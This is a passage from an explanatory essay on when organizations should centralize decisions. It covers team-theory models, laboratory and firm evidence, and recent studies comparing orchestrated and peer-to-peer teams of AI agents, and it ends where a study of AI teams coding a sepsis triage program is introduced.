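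These thresholds assume that agents who want a wider view must give up their fresh reading and use data that all have the same age. An agent who keeps the fresh reading and adds the old ones can't do worse, since it could ignore the old ones. With the two sensors, combining a current reading from one with an old reading from the other gives a squared error of 1/4 × (1 − e^(−2τ/T)). This is half the error from two old readings, and it is below the error from one current reading alone, however old the other reading is.

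The gain is similar in the two-division company. At δ = 1, when reports are 0.29 coherence times old, a headquarters that relies on them loses 0.67, the same as managers who know their own markets but never talk. Managers who combine the old reports with what they currently see in their own markets lose 0.52. If managers share a goal and reading each other's reports takes them no time or effort, delay is always a reason to leave the decisions with them.

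However, people have limited capacity to read. The manager who chose today's newspaper over a summary of old news could not read both. A headquarters that spares its managers from reading forty reports each can therefore still be worth having, especially when δ is large and conditions change slowly.

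## What happens when people play these games in a laboratory?

All the models so far assume that people make the best use of what they know. This is hard to check in a real company, because outsiders rarely learn what its managers privately knew. In a laboratory, the experimenters hand out the private information and set the payoffs, so they can compare what people knew, what they told each other and what they did.

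### Students as division managers

Evdokimov and Garfagnini (2019), in *Communication and behavior in organizations*, tested the two-division model with 238 undergraduates in Mexico City. Each division manager saw a number between −1 and 1 representing the division's ideal design, and sent one number as a message. In some sessions, the two managers exchanged messages and then each chose a design. In others, both sent their messages to a third player, who chose the two designs and earned the average of the managers' payoffs.

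Each manager's payoff depended only on their own division's results (λ = 1). A gap between the designs reduced payoffs either a third as much (δ = 1/3) or three times as much (δ = 3) as an equal gap between a design and its ideal. Each student played 15 rounds under one set of rules, changing partners at random, and lost 3 pesos for every point lost.

With managers this selfish, the theory predicts slightly smaller losses when headquarters decides, at both values of δ. When δ is 1/3, the two divisions together should lose 0.66 points a round if headquarters decides and 0.69 if the managers do. When δ is 3, they should lose 0.35 and 0.37.

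### How much the messages revealed

Players also earned money by guessing the numbers they had not seen, and their guesses show how much they learned from the messages. The table compares the communication loss S predicted by the theory with the loss observed in the experiment.

| Need for coordination δ | Messages go to | Predicted S | Measured S | Without missing minus signs | Without any reversed signs |
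|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | The other manager | 0.21 | 0.43 | 0.24 | 0.09 |
| 1/3 | Headquarters | 0.06 | 0.18 | 0.07 | 0.03 |
| 3 | The other manager | 0.16 | 0.22 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| 3 | Headquarters | 0.13 | 0.40 | 0.17 | 0.10 |

When coordination mattered little, managers told headquarters more than they told each other, as the theory predicts. They also told each other more when coordination mattered a lot. The theory predicts that reports to headquarters get worse as δ rises, but the figure of 0.40 is too imprecise to confirm this.

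The last two columns come from the *Supplement* (2019) to the paper. If a manager sees −0.7 but types 0.7, a listener who trusts the message makes four times the squared error of one who ignores it. If the missing minus signs were typing errors, the messages were about as informative as the theory predicts. If all reversed signs were typing errors, the messages were more informative than predicted in all four cases.

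Many players were honest, although in the theory exact reporting can't last. On average, players reported their exact number 60 to 70 per cent of the time, and 75 of the 238 never reported anything else.

### What people did with the messages

The decisions were much worse than the messages. The next table shows the average squared gap between a design and its ideal, the average squared gap between the two designs, and the points both divisions lost per round. Each cell gives the prediction, then the result.

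| δ | Who decides | Gap between design and ideal | Gap between designs | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | Managers | 0.03 → 0.22 | 0.27 → 0.32 | 0.69 → 1.96 |
| 1/3 | Headquarters | 0.07 → 0.08 | 0.11 → 0.52 | 0.66 → 1.50 |
| 3 | Managers | 0.13 → 0.34 | 0.02 → 0.23 | 0.37 → 2.03 |
| 3 | Headquarters | 0.17 → 0.28 | 0.003 → 0.26 | 0.35 → 2.11 |

When the students played with δ = 1/3, headquarters adapted better and the managers coordinated better, the opposite of the predicted pattern. With δ = 3, the structures did not differ significantly in adaptation or coordination.

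Players in the headquarters role paid too little attention to coordination. When δ = 1/3 and headquarters believes the ideal designs are 1 and 0, it should choose 0.71 and 0.29. The average player's rule instead gives 0.95 and 0.05, which is almost what each manager asked for. Managers who made their own decisions paid too much attention to coordination. At the same δ, they should have given their own ideal design a weight of 0.75, but they gave it 0.49.

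Evdokimov and Garfagnini estimated the value of δ, the need for coordination, that would make each group's decisions correct. When δ was 0.33, headquarters acted as if it were 0.03 and the managers as if it were about 1.1. When δ was 3, headquarters acted as if it were 0.55 and the managers as if it were about 16. These biases mostly persisted over the 15 rounds.

To separate bad decisions from bad information, the two economists calculated what players would have lost if they had kept their beliefs but chosen designs as the theory prescribes. The players lost 1.39 points more than predicted. Poor information alone would have added 0.08 points, so their decisions account for 94 per cent of the excess.

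Some of that excess comes from inconsistency rather than a shared bias. At δ = 3, a headquarters that knew both ideals and followed the average player's rule would have lost about 0.56 points instead of 2.11. But some players in that role ignored coordination almost entirely, while others ignored adaptation. A player who ignored all the information and always chose zero would have lost only about 0.67 points.

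The experiment therefore can't show which structure is better. Headquarters lost less at δ = 1/3, though the evidence for a difference is weak, and at δ = 3 the results were about equal. The theory predicts a difference of 0.02 or 0.03 points, which would be very hard to detect among losses of around 2 points.

### Acting on what is uncertain

Evdokimov and Garfagnini found that in both centralized and decentralized structures, people gave too much weight to the loss they were unsure about. A manager knows the local ideal but has to guess the other manager's design, while headquarters chooses both designs but has to guess the ideals.

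To test this, the economists ran four more sessions at δ = 3, with 60 students, in which everyone saw both ideals. The average bias disappeared. Managers acted as if δ were about 3.4 and headquarters as if it were about 2.2, and neither figure differs significantly from 3. The economists did not repeat the test at δ = 1/3.

The follow-up also makes ordinary generosity an unlikely explanation. Managers who cared about each other's earnings should still have coordinated too much when they knew both ideals. Generosity can't explain headquarters' mistakes either, because headquarters' payoff already reflected both divisions' results. Risk aversion pushes decisions in the observed direction, but in simulations a reasonable amount of it explained only 4 to 17 per cent of headquarters' failure to coordinate.

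Ambiguity aversion, a dislike of not knowing the odds, explained more of the failure. A listener who doesn't know how senders choose their messages may prepare for the worst interpretation. In simulations, ambiguity aversion and risk aversion together accounted for 16 to 50 per cent of the failure. Players may also have rewarded senders for sharing information by giving their messages extra weight. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

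### Choosing one of five products

In the two-division model, once the messages have arrived, only one pair of designs has each manager responding best to the other. Many real decisions have several such combinations, and people have to settle on one. Brandts and Cooper (2025), in *Managerial Leadership, Truth-Telling, and Efficient Coordination*, studied this problem with 567 students in Valencia, in groups of three that stayed together for 18 rounds.

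Two division managers each end up with a product numbered from 1 to 5. The first always likes product 5 best, and the second likes product 1 best. In each round, the computer also picks one of the five products at random as the best for the company. Both division managers see which one it is, but the central manager, who earns the sum of their payoffs, doesn't. Each division manager earns

54 − 14 × (distance between the two products) − 7 × (distance from own favorite) − 4 × (distance from the best product)

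If the best product is 1 and both divisions use it, the first manager earns 26 and the second 54, for a total of 80. If both use product 3 instead, each earns 32, for a total of 64. The company earns 80 whenever both divisions use the best product. If they always use product 3, the safe choice, the company earns 70.4 on average and the two managers earn equal amounts.

If the division managers choose, any common product is an equilibrium, including the best one. If the central manager chooses after hearing their reports, theory predicts that the reports will be useless, because the two division managers want to pull the choice in opposite directions. The central manager does best to ignore the reports and choose product 3. In theory, delegation can therefore earn more, but only if the division managers settle on the best product, which Brandts and Cooper doubted they would do.

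They compared seven arrangements. Players could not communicate at all, could send only fixed messages, such as a product number, or could chat freely for two minutes. In the last nine rounds, the results were:

| Who chooses | Communication | Rounds with matching products | Average total earnings | Share of the possible gain over always choosing 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Division managers | None | 70% | 61.4 | −108% |
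| Division managers | Fixed messages to each other | 78% | 65.7 | −58% |
| Division managers | Fixed advice from the central manager | 70% | 64.4 | −77% |
| Central manager | Fixed reports from the division managers | 99.6% | 71.7 | 7% |
| Division managers | Chat with each other | 98% | 72.2 | 14% |
| Division managers | Chat that includes the central manager | 91% | 71.6 | 3% |
| Central manager | Chat that includes everyone | 100% | 75.2 | 44% |

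When the division managers chose, both knew which product was best, so they lost money because they failed to settle on it, not because information was hidden. Without communication, they chose different products in almost a third of rounds. Chat prevented most of these mismatches, but when product 3 wasn't the best product, they still used it more often than the best one.

Advice from the central manager was unreliable. With chat, four of the 27 groups that received advice earned the maximum in all of the last nine rounds, but five were among the nine worst groups in the three chat arrangements. Some central managers said almost nothing.

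### Honest reports and careless readers

With fixed reports, the division managers told the truth 58 per cent of the time. If they had always named their favorite product, their reports would have been true only 20 per cent of the time. Even when the truth hurt a manager most, 25 per cent of reports were true. When managers lied in their own favor, about a third of the lies named a product other than their favorite.

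Unlike in the two-division company, the central manager could compare two reports on the same fact. The division managers usually lied in opposite directions, so matching reports were true 98 per cent of the time. Yet central managers failed to follow matching reports 18 per cent of the time. When one division reported 5 and the other reported 1, the best response was to choose 3, but only 35 per cent of central managers did.

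The central managers would have done better by following the reports when they matched and choosing 3 otherwise. Over all 18 rounds, this rule would have earned 73.1 on average, compared with 70.8 for their actual choices and 71.0 for always choosing 3. Careless reading of the reports therefore accounts for at least 2.3 of the 9.2 points by which groups fell short of 80. False reports account for the other 6.9, although a cleverer rule might have recovered some of that. Lying therefore did more damage here than in the Mexico City experiment, where most of the loss came from decisions.

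The simple rule would not keep purely selfish managers honest. When the best product is 1, the first manager earns 26 if both reports are true, but can earn 32 by lying so that the reports disagree. A modest dislike of lying would outweigh this gain. Brandts and Cooper show that honesty can be an equilibrium if managers dislike each step away from the truth more than losing 3 units.

### Why did chat reduce lying?

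Lying almost disappeared when the central manager decided after a free chat. Someone truthfully revealed the best product in 68 per cent of chats, and someone lied about it in only 3 per cent. This was the only arrangement that earned significantly more than always choosing 3.

To find out which feature of chat mattered, Brandts and Cooper then ran another version with fixed messages that imitated several of its features. These messages reduced lying less than half as much as real chat, and they did not improve earnings. So the division managers were probably not honest merely because the central manager had asked for the truth, or because they could expose each other's lies. Something about free conversation itself seems to matter, but Brandts and Cooper don't know what.

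Brandts and Cooper conclude that existing theories may underestimate centralization because they overestimate how willing people are to distort what they say in free conversation. This is plausible, but the managers in their game had little to gain by lying and knew that the other manager had seen the same fact. In the Mexico City experiment, each manager had separate information but players could send only numbers, so it can't show whether conversation would have improved headquarters' decisions there too.

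Even with honest conversation, groups missed more than half of the possible gain. When product 3 wasn't the best, they chose the best product in 51 per cent of rounds and product 3 in 34 per cent. Fairness may help to explain the choice of product 3, since it came up in 44 per cent of conversations and product 3 always gives the division managers equal pay.

Two earlier working papers describe similar results. In Cooper and Brandts (2015), *Centralized vs. Decentralized Management*, centralization outperformed decentralization even though central managers used information poorly. In Cooper and Brandts (2018), *Truth Be Told*, centralization with free chat did best because the divisions almost never lied. Both papers come from the same research program as the 2025 article and probably share some of its data, so they don't independently confirm its results.

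### When the person in charge is one of the players

In both experiments, the central player earned more when the two divisions together earned more. In *Centralization vs. Decentralization*, Camera, Charness and Chemaya studied networks of traders who must record who is entitled to which payments. One participant can have sole authority over the records, or everyone can share it. Both arrangements have several equilibria, some better for everyone than others.

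Without communication, every arrangement in *Centralization vs. Decentralization* led to poor results, including one in which authority alternated. When participants could communicate, shared authority led to accurate records and the highest possible profits, but a single authority did not. In the Valencia experiment, by contrast, communication helped most when one person decided.

The difference in who held authority may explain this. The central manager in Valencia had no favorite product, while the single authority in the trading network was a participant whose own payments were at stake. The trading network is therefore closer to one division deciding for both than to an impartial headquarters. But the tasks also differed, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of self-interest.

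### Letting managers choose the structure

In these experiments, the researchers decided who had authority, but real managers often choose whether to delegate. *Reflection and Risk*, by John Hamman and Miguel Martínez-Carrasco, describes an experiment in which managers select a team and choose whether to keep the right to assign tasks or give it to the workers. Keeping control makes more sense when the manager is well informed and the workers' interests differ more from the manager's.

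Players' choices moved broadly in the direction the theory predicts, but many players simplified the problem in ways that could cost them money. Players who scored higher on cognitive ability chose better teams, and players more willing to take risks made better decisions about delegation. Some managers may therefore keep control because they dislike the risk of handing it over, even when the workers would make better decisions.

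## What do data from companies show?

The two-division model is hard to test with company data because it predicts centralization only when a strong need for coordination is combined with strong own-division bias. A good test therefore needs measures of how much decisions depend on each other, how biased the managers are and who decides, all for the same companies. Most studies have only one or two of these.

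### Twelve stores in Tokyo

Dessein, Lo and Minami (2021), in *Coordination and Organization Design*, studied twelve general merchandise stores that one large retailer runs in the Tokyo area. A typical store employs about 480 people and sells products ranging from fish to cosmetics. Each department has a manager who reports to the store manager. All 189 department managers filled in a questionnaire, and 168 gave answers complete enough to use. The managers have the same rank and pay rules, including a bonus that depends partly on sales and gross profit, so bias probably varies less among them than it would across companies.

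To measure who decides, the three researchers asked each manager which of 15 tasks, such as pricing, ordering, marketing and training, were part of the job. They treated a higher number of tasks as more decentralization. Managers also rated, from 1 to 7, how important smooth coordination with other departments was to doing their job well.

The third measure was local volatility, or how unpredictably a department's local conditions change. Managers rated the unpredictability of local demand and its effect on their sales and profits, again from 1 to 7. For about 130 departments that sell directly, the researchers also calculated how far, on average, monthly sales had missed the plan over two years.

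### Why volatility could favor either side

In the two-division model, volatility multiplies every loss by the same amount, so it doesn't change which structure is better. Dessein and colleagues make volatility matter by adding the cost of carrying out a task, which may be lower in the department or at the centre. They also assume that the store manager sometimes learns about local changes directly. A department manager always knows about these changes but has to tell other departments how they are responding, and some of those messages fail, while the store manager's instructions always get through.

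Suppose the store manager learns of half the local changes and department managers care about the whole store. The model then gives these losses, before counting the cost of the work:

| Need for coordination × chance that a message fails | Volatility (variance) | Loss if the department manager decides | Loss if the store manager decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| 0.25 | 4 | 0.8 | 2.0 |
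| 4 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 4 | 3.2 | 2.0 |

In the first two rows, the department manager makes better decisions. If the store manager can do the work for 0.6 less, the store manager should keep the task when volatility is 1, because the department manager's better decisions would save only 0.3. When volatility is 4, those decisions would save 1.2, so the task should go to the department manager. In the last two rows, the store manager makes better decisions, so higher volatility can move a task from the department manager to the store manager.

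Volatility should therefore favor decentralization when coordination needs are low and centralization when they are high. The two-division model makes a similar prediction if tasks have costs and managers are biased enough. If bias is small, the model implies that volatility always favors decentralization. The Tokyo data contain no direct measure of bias, so they can't distinguish between the two models.

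### What the researchers found

Taken alone, volatility made little difference. Each extra point of demand uncertainty went with 0.26 more tasks, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero. The picture changed when the researchers let the effect depend on the need for coordination. After they allowed for experience, education, age and gender, their estimate was:

extra tasks per point of uncertainty = 2.06 − 0.33 × need for coordination

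For a manager who rated the need for coordination at 4, a low score in this group, an increase in uncertainty from 1 to 5 was associated with about three more tasks, or 28 per cent more. For a manager who rated it at 7, the same increase was associated with about one fewer task, or 10 per cent fewer.

In the formula, the link between volatility and decentralization changes sign when the need for coordination is rated about 6.2, which is above the average rating in most departments. Volatility therefore went with more decentralization over most of the scale, and with centralization only for managers near the top. Among managers whose need for coordination was above the median, those with volatile sales had significantly fewer tasks, but the managers' own ratings of uncertainty had no significant effect. The evidence that coordination weakens the link between volatility and decentralization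 is stronger than the evidence that it reverses the link.

The reversal came from five tasks: marketing, customer service, property management, IT management and e-commerce. The researchers call these coordination-intensive and report that departments hold relatively few of them, as theory predicts. But the researchers classified tasks by asking managers how much discretion they had when coordinating with their peers, and entered a zero when a task was not part of the job. The five tasks with the lowest average scores became the coordination-intensive group, so tasks that few departments hold were likely to end up in it regardless of how much coordination they required.

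### Could something else explain the pattern?

The retailer didn't assign tasks or volatility at random, so the researchers checked several other explanations. Cooperative people might choose jobs that need coordination, and managers who called themselves agreeable did report a greater need for it. The main result held after controlling for agreeableness and two other personality traits, and also when comparing managers of the same kind of department in different stores.

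Another possibility is that volatility makes managers too busy to take on more tasks. The researchers used the number of subordinates as a rough measure of how busy a manager was. If overload explained the result, volatility should have reduced the number of tasks most for managers with many subordinates, but it didn't.

Managers' answers are harder to interpret because the same people reported their tasks, their need for coordination and their uncertainty. A manager with many tasks may simply notice more uncertainty. The sales records avoid part of this problem and show a similar pattern. But managers' ratings of uncertainty had almost no correlation (0.01) with how far their sales missed the plan, so the two measures seem to capture different things.

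The researchers also tested whether a department manager has more tasks when the centre finds local conditions harder to understand. They compared each manager's experience with that of a more senior manager in the store. Department managers with a larger experience advantage tended to have more tasks, whatever the need for coordination. This fits the theory, but the retailer may just give more tasks to experienced people. The experience gap is closely correlated with the department manager's own experience, which the analysis did not include.

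Even if all these checks are convincing, the study shows how one retailer allocates tasks, not whether its allocation raises profits. Company executives told the researchers that top-down decisions are sometimes more efficient than communication between departments, so the pattern may partly reflect their beliefs about coordination.

### Bias, trust and computers

Evidence on bias is less direct. In the Tokyo stores, managers who wanted to become executives had more tasks. The researchers suggest that such managers care more about the whole store, but add that ambitious people may simply ask for more responsibility.

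Bloom, Sadun and Van Reenen (2007) collected data on several thousand firms in the United States, Europe and Asia and found that plant managers had more control over hiring, investment, production and sales in regions where people trust each other more. *Incomplete Contracts and the Internal Organization of Firms* (Aghion, Bloom and Van Reenen, 2013) treats trust as a stand-in for shared preferences. On that reading, the finding supports the prediction that small bias favors decentralization. But trust could also make headquarters more willing to believe what plant managers report, which would make centralization work better. The finding also does not show whether bias matters more where coordination matters more, which is the distinctive prediction of the two-division model.

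In some data, decisions are more centralized where coordination matters more. McElheran (2014), in *Delegation in Multi‐Establishment Firms*, studied which company sites can buy their own information technology. Sites had more authority where adapting to local conditions was worth more, and less where coordinating within the firm was worth more. Sites that contributed more to the firm's sales also had more authority. This might be because adaptation is worth more at large sites, but the manager of a site that earns most of a firm's money also has interests close to the firm's own, which could explain the pattern too.

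These results fit the simple rule that a greater need for coordination calls for more centralization. They fit the two-division model equally well, because in that model a higher δ can move a company towards centralization but never away from it. To tell the two apart, researchers would have to check whether companies with a strong need for coordination and little bias decentralize.

### Too many kinds of detergent

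The theory also predicts that biased managers in decentralized companies will make their products differ too much from one another, even where decentralization is the best structure available. Thomas (2010), in *Too Many Products*, tested this with laundry detergent in Britain, Germany, Italy and Spain, a case very close to the two-division company. Procter & Gamble and Unilever made their detergents in shared regional factories, but a manager in each country chose the range for each brand. Their incentives depended on the brand's local performance, so they had little reason to consider the cost of producing another variety.

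Tastes differ between the four countries, so some variety is worthwhile. To find out how much, Thomas used household purchase records from 2000 to 2003 to estimate what buyers in each country wanted. She then calculated what would happen if a brand replaced a local product with a nearly identical one it already sold in another country. In Britain, for example, Ariel could replace its 30-wash pack of concentrated liquid with the 35-wash pack it sold in Germany. In these calculations, each brand kept the same number of products in each country, so shoppers and shops would notice little change.

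Unilever could have stopped making 7 of the 23 varieties of Surf it sold in Britain, Italy and Spain without a significant fall in revenue net of variable costs, and Procter & Gamble could have done the same with 6 of its 31 varieties of Ariel. Each would have saved the fixed cost of making those varieties.

Finding no significant fall does not rule out a real loss, because imprecise estimates can hide one. Thomas checked this by swapping in very different products, and some of those swaps changed sales significantly. For Ariel in Germany, the estimates were too imprecise to support any conclusion. The calculations also assume that competitors would not respond.

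The study shows that decentralization had a drawback, but it can't show that centralization would have been better. All the large detergent companies left these choices to country managers, so Thomas had no centralized company to compare them with. A central office might have removed the surplus packs but misjudged what Italians wanted.

### Decentralized firms in a recession

*Turbulence, Firm Decentralization and Growth in Bad Times* (Aghion, Bloom and colleagues, 2017) compares how centralized and decentralized firms performed through the 2008–09 recession. It measures how much control plant managers had beforehand over investment, hiring, new products and sales. One dataset covers medium-sized manufacturers in ten countries, and the other covers 8,774 American plants.

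In the ten countries, firms in industries where exports fell lost about 8.2 per cent of their sales a year if they were relatively decentralized and 11.8 per cent if they were relatively centralized. The gap was 3.6 percentage points, compared with 3.5 in the American data. In industries where exports didn't fall, the two kinds of firm in the ten countries did equally well.

Decentralized firms did better during the recession but had no similar advantage before it, so they were probably not just better run in general. Their advantage came mainly from control over sales and new products, and it was larger in industries where product ranges or share prices became more volatile. These results suggest that local knowledge is worth more when conditions change quickly.

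Based on the Tokyo results, we would expect decentralization to have a smaller advantage, or none, in firms whose plants depend heavily on one another. Aghion and colleagues tested this by comparing firms of different sizes, firms with one or several plants, and firms that did or did not operate in several countries or industries. None of these differences significantly affected the advantage. However, they are crude measures of the need for coordination, since a company can own plants in five countries and run them almost separately. Departments in one store, by contrast, share customers, floor space and sometimes staff. The recession data therefore support decentralization in volatile conditions, but they are a weak test of whether the need for coordination reduces its advantage.

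### General Motors and BP

Business writers more often discuss this choice using examples from famous companies. As Alonso and colleagues recount, Alfred Sloan set up a General Technical Committee at General Motors in 1923 so that engineers from different divisions could exchange ideas. Division managers kept full control of their operations. The committee occasionally approved a new device or recommended a policy, but Sloan later wrote that it mostly passed on information. He also credited a bonus plan, which paid executives out of the whole corporation's profits, with making division managers think about more than their own divisions.

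BP's exploration division took a similar approach in the 1990s. It gave the heads of several dozen units wide authority and put them in peer groups where they advised and helped one another. Part of their reward depended on results beyond their own unit.

In the two-division model, pay for firm-wide results lowers λ, which makes managers' messages more informative, both to each other in committees and peer groups and to headquarters. Good results at General Motors or BP therefore can't show that decentralization caused them. A stronger headquarters with the same bonus plan might have done nearly as well.

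Alonso and colleagues mention other well-known companies, Procter & Gamble and the commercial vehicles division of DaimlerChrysler, that instead centralized when they needed more coordination, so it is easy to find examples for either side.

Case studies are even less reliable when the companies are chosen because they succeeded. Suppose 100 companies coordinate through committees and 10 of them prosper, while another 100 centralize and 30 prosper. A writer who visits only the 10 prosperous companies with committees will hear convincing accounts of how committees helped. The writer will miss the 90 companies that had committees and did not prosper, and won't learn that centralized companies prospered three times as often.

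## When AI agents share one goal, should an orchestrator direct them?

Researchers can compare structures more directly with AI agents than with companies, because they can give the same model the same hundred tasks with and without a directing agent and count how many it solves. They can't rerun a company's year with a different structure. An agent here is a language model that repeatedly takes a step, such as a web search or an edit to a program, reads the result and chooses the next step. In a team, several agents run at once, each with its own record of what it has read and done.

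Copies of one model working on one task for one user are closer to the teams in team theory than most groups of people are. No agent has a division to favor, so none should have a reason to exaggerate. But they still know different things, because each has read different documents. An agent that has worked through a company's accounts can pass on its findings only in a message, which leaves out most of the detail, and the other agents must use some of their limited capacity to read it. The argument that peers can always copy a centre rests on the assumption that this reading uses no capacity. For AI agents, the reading is a large part of the problem, as it is for the managers in Radner's model.

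### Four ways to arrange a team

The largest controlled comparison so far comes from Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*. They tested a single agent against four kinds of team:

| Arrangement | Who talks to whom | How the team reaches its answer |
|---|---|---|
| Independent agents | Nobody | The system joins the agents' separate answers without comparing them |
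| Orchestrator | Each worker to the orchestrator | An agent called the orchestrator splits up the task, assigns the parts, checks the results and combines them |
| Peer-to-peer team | Every agent to every other | The agents debate in rounds and settle on an answer, with nobody directing them |
| Hybrid | Workers to the orchestrator, and to a limited extent to each other | The orchestrator combines the results |

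An orchestrator has less control than headquarters does in the two-division model. It assigns tasks and decides what goes into the answer, but the workers choose their own searches and calculations. A single agent is closest to a headquarters that decides everything, and it needs no reports because it reads everything itself.

Kim and colleagues tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, the strongest being GPT-5, on six benchmarks (standard sets of tasks). They ran 260 configurations, each a combination of a model, an arrangement and a benchmark. The teams normally had three working agents, and all arrangements used the same instructions and tools. The table covers five of the benchmarks and shows relative changes, so a rise from 35 to 63 per cent appears as +81 per cent.

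| Type of task | Single agent's success rate | Independent agents | Orchestrator | Peers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | +57% | +81% | +75% |
| Open-ended web search | 32% | −35% | 0% | +9% |
| Office work with many tools | 63% | −11% | −1% | +6% |
| Fixing software | 52% | −15% | −3% | −5% |
| Planning steps in the game Minecraft | 57% | −70% | −50% | −42% |

On the sixth benchmark, a set of command-line tasks, independent agents did 2 per cent better than a single agent and orchestrated teams did 19 per cent worse. Averaged over all benchmarks and kinds of team, teams did 0.3 per cent worse than a single agent.

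Records of the agents' actions help explain the extremes. In financial analysis, an orchestrator could assign one worker to the news and regulatory filings, another to the company's reports and a third to its operations, then combine their findings. A single agent had to go through the same sources in sequence and didn't get far into any of them. In Minecraft, a single agent could make a stone wall in three steps by looking up the recipe, placing the stone and crafting the wall. An orchestrator assigned the recipe to one worker, the inventory to another and the crafting to a third, though only the crafting was necessary.

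Of these tasks, Minecraft planning needs the most coordination, since each step depends on the one before. Neither an orchestrator nor letting the agents talk helped. A single agent handling every step did best, much as the firm in Dessein and Santos's model sometimes gives one worker several linked tasks. Teams did best on financial analysis, which splits into parts that hardly affect each other until the end.

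The comparison probably favors the teams slightly. Kim and colleagues tried to give every arrangement the same computing budget, averaging about 4,800 tokens (word fragments) of reasoning per attempt. But they found that an orchestrated team took 28 turns per task, compared with 7 for a single agent, and had less than a third as many successes per token.

### Seventeen times the errors?

The best-known figures from this research, on error amplification, estimate from the text the agents produced how much extra work coordination failures caused. With a single agent as the baseline of 1, the figure was 17.2 for independent agents, 7.8 for peers, 5.1 for hybrids and 4.4 for orchestrated teams. These figures don't measure how often teams failed. A single agent failed on about 53 per cent of tasks, and teams failed only about 1.1 to 1.3 times as often.

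Checking seems to reduce some kinds of mistake. Independent agents left out a fact they needed about 24 per cent of the time, compared with 11 per cent for peers and 8 per cent for orchestrated teams. An orchestrator or a debating peer reads the work before it goes into the answer, but nobody does this for an independent agent. Headquarters in the two-division model can't check reports at all. Hybrid teams, which have both an orchestrator and communication between peers, misread messages or clashed over who was doing what in 12 per cent of cases, against 2 per cent with only an orchestrator and 3 per cent with only peers. They also took the most turns.

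### How well can a formula choose the arrangement?

Kim and colleagues also fitted a formula that predicts a configuration's success rate from the model's general ability, the number of agents and tools, the single agent's score and measures of coordination such as extra turns and error amplification. It explains about 37 per cent of the variation among configurations that they left out when fitting it (R² = 0.373). A simpler formula with only the model's ability, the number of tools and the number of agents explains 36 per cent (R² = 0.360), so the single agent's score and the coordination measures together add about one percentage point.

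One reason may be how coordination was measured. Each arrangement has one error amplification value for all benchmarks, so the formula can't capture that checking matters more for accounts than for Minecraft. Error amplification had no significant effect of its own.

The full formula is better at ranking arrangements than at predicting scores. It identified the best arrangement for 87 per cent of the held-out configurations, although these came from the same six benchmarks. It also implies that extra agents stop helping once a single agent solves more than about 45 per cent of the tasks. The results in the table are broadly consistent with this, since no team gained more than 6 per cent on the three tasks where a single agent exceeded that level.

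The evidence for the ceiling is weaker than Kim and colleagues suggest when they call it their most robust finding. Their data contain only six kinds of task, and when they account for this, the ceiling term is no longer statistically significant (p = 0.105). The effect of the single agent's score remains significant, but it mainly shows that teams also do well on tasks where one agent does well.

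### What changes with newer models

A later version of the work tests the formula on three models that it had not been fitted to, using the web-search benchmark. The success rates were:

| Model | Single agent | Independent | Orchestrator | Peers | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 45% | 35% | 48% | 48% | 39% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 36% | 40% | 44% | 50% | 44% |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 34% | 36% | 48% | 40% | 40% |

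The formula predicted that the hybrid would be best for all three models, with a success rate of 56 per cent, and was wrong each time. Peers' earlier advantage in web search was also inconsistent. Peers won with one model, the orchestrator won with another and they tied with the third. Each score comes from at most 100 tasks, so a gap of a few points could be chance. The best team still beat the single agent with every model.

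Kim and colleagues also mixed strong and weak models in one team. In all three companies' model families, a weak orchestrator with strong workers scored 2 to 5 points higher at web search than a strong orchestrator with weak workers. By contrast, Garicano's theory of knowledge hierarchies puts the expert at the top. A web-search team may differ because its workers do the reading, and an orchestrator can't use a fact that a worker overlooked.

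### Sliding between the two

An organization can use both centralized and decentralized structures within one task. Peng, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Degrees of Freedom in Multi-Agent Coordination*, built a system with a setting, d, that ranges from 0 to 1. At 0, the whole task goes to a centralized system, in which a controller plans, picks workers and reviews what they produce. At 1, it goes to a decentralized system, in which whichever agent holds the task can do it, split it or pass it on. In between, a coordinator breaks the task into pieces and sends each one to either system at random, with odds that depend on d.

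They tried 15 settings, two or three times each, with one model and the same five agents throughout. The agents also kept experience from practice problems. Accuracy was:

| Test | Fully centralized (d = 0) | Fully decentralized (d = 1) | Best mixed setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| BBH, reasoning puzzles | 21.7% | 95.3% | 88.7% |
| AIME, contest mathematics | 61.9% | 48.1% | 66.7% |
| MMLU-Pro, after practice on BBH | 66.2% | 84.1% | 85.6% |
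| MMLU-Pro, after practice on MMLU-Pro | 70.5% | 64.3% | 84.8% |
| RBench-T, graduate-level questions | 55.8% | 55.4% | 73.0% |
| SMFR, a further reasoning test | 24.3% | 4.2% | 41.1% |

A mixed setting had the highest average in five of the six cases, but this is weak evidence for a compromise because 13 of the 15 settings were mixed. If all 15 were equally good, we would expect a mixed one to have the highest average in 5.2 of the six cases by chance.

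Luck can't explain all of these results. All 13 mixed settings beat both extremes on RBench-T and SMFR, and 12 of them did on MMLU-Pro after practice on the same test. But the mixed settings also break the task into pieces first, which the two extremes don't, and this gives them an advantage unrelated to sharing authority. The best setting on SMFR sends almost every piece to the centralized system, and the best on MMLU-Pro after practice on BBH sends every piece to the decentralized one. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that their results don't show that mixing causes the gains.

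Their figures allow a fairer comparison. The coordinator cuts the task into small pieces up to d = 0.5 and larger ones above that. Within each range, the probability of sending a piece to the decentralized system rises from almost zero to one or nearly one. Real mixtures can therefore be compared, at the same piece size, with settings that send practically all the pieces to one system. In the 12 comparisons across six cases and two sizes, a real mixture wins five, ties one and loses six. Four of the wins are by about a percentage point or less, and one is by three points. So splitting the task may well have helped, but there is little sign that dividing authority over the pieces did.

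Large pieces did make the team's results less predictable, with 1.1 to 4 times as much variance from run to run. Peng and colleagues suggest that a large piece leaves more choices to the agent that receives it, so small differences early on can grow.

### Eight coders and nobody in charge of the patients

So far, success has meant getting an answer right. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) examines teams that must also weigh a danger that no single part of the work contains. The agents had to write a program that reads hospital records and decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient costs $4,000, sending a patient home costs $500, and a missed case is fatal.

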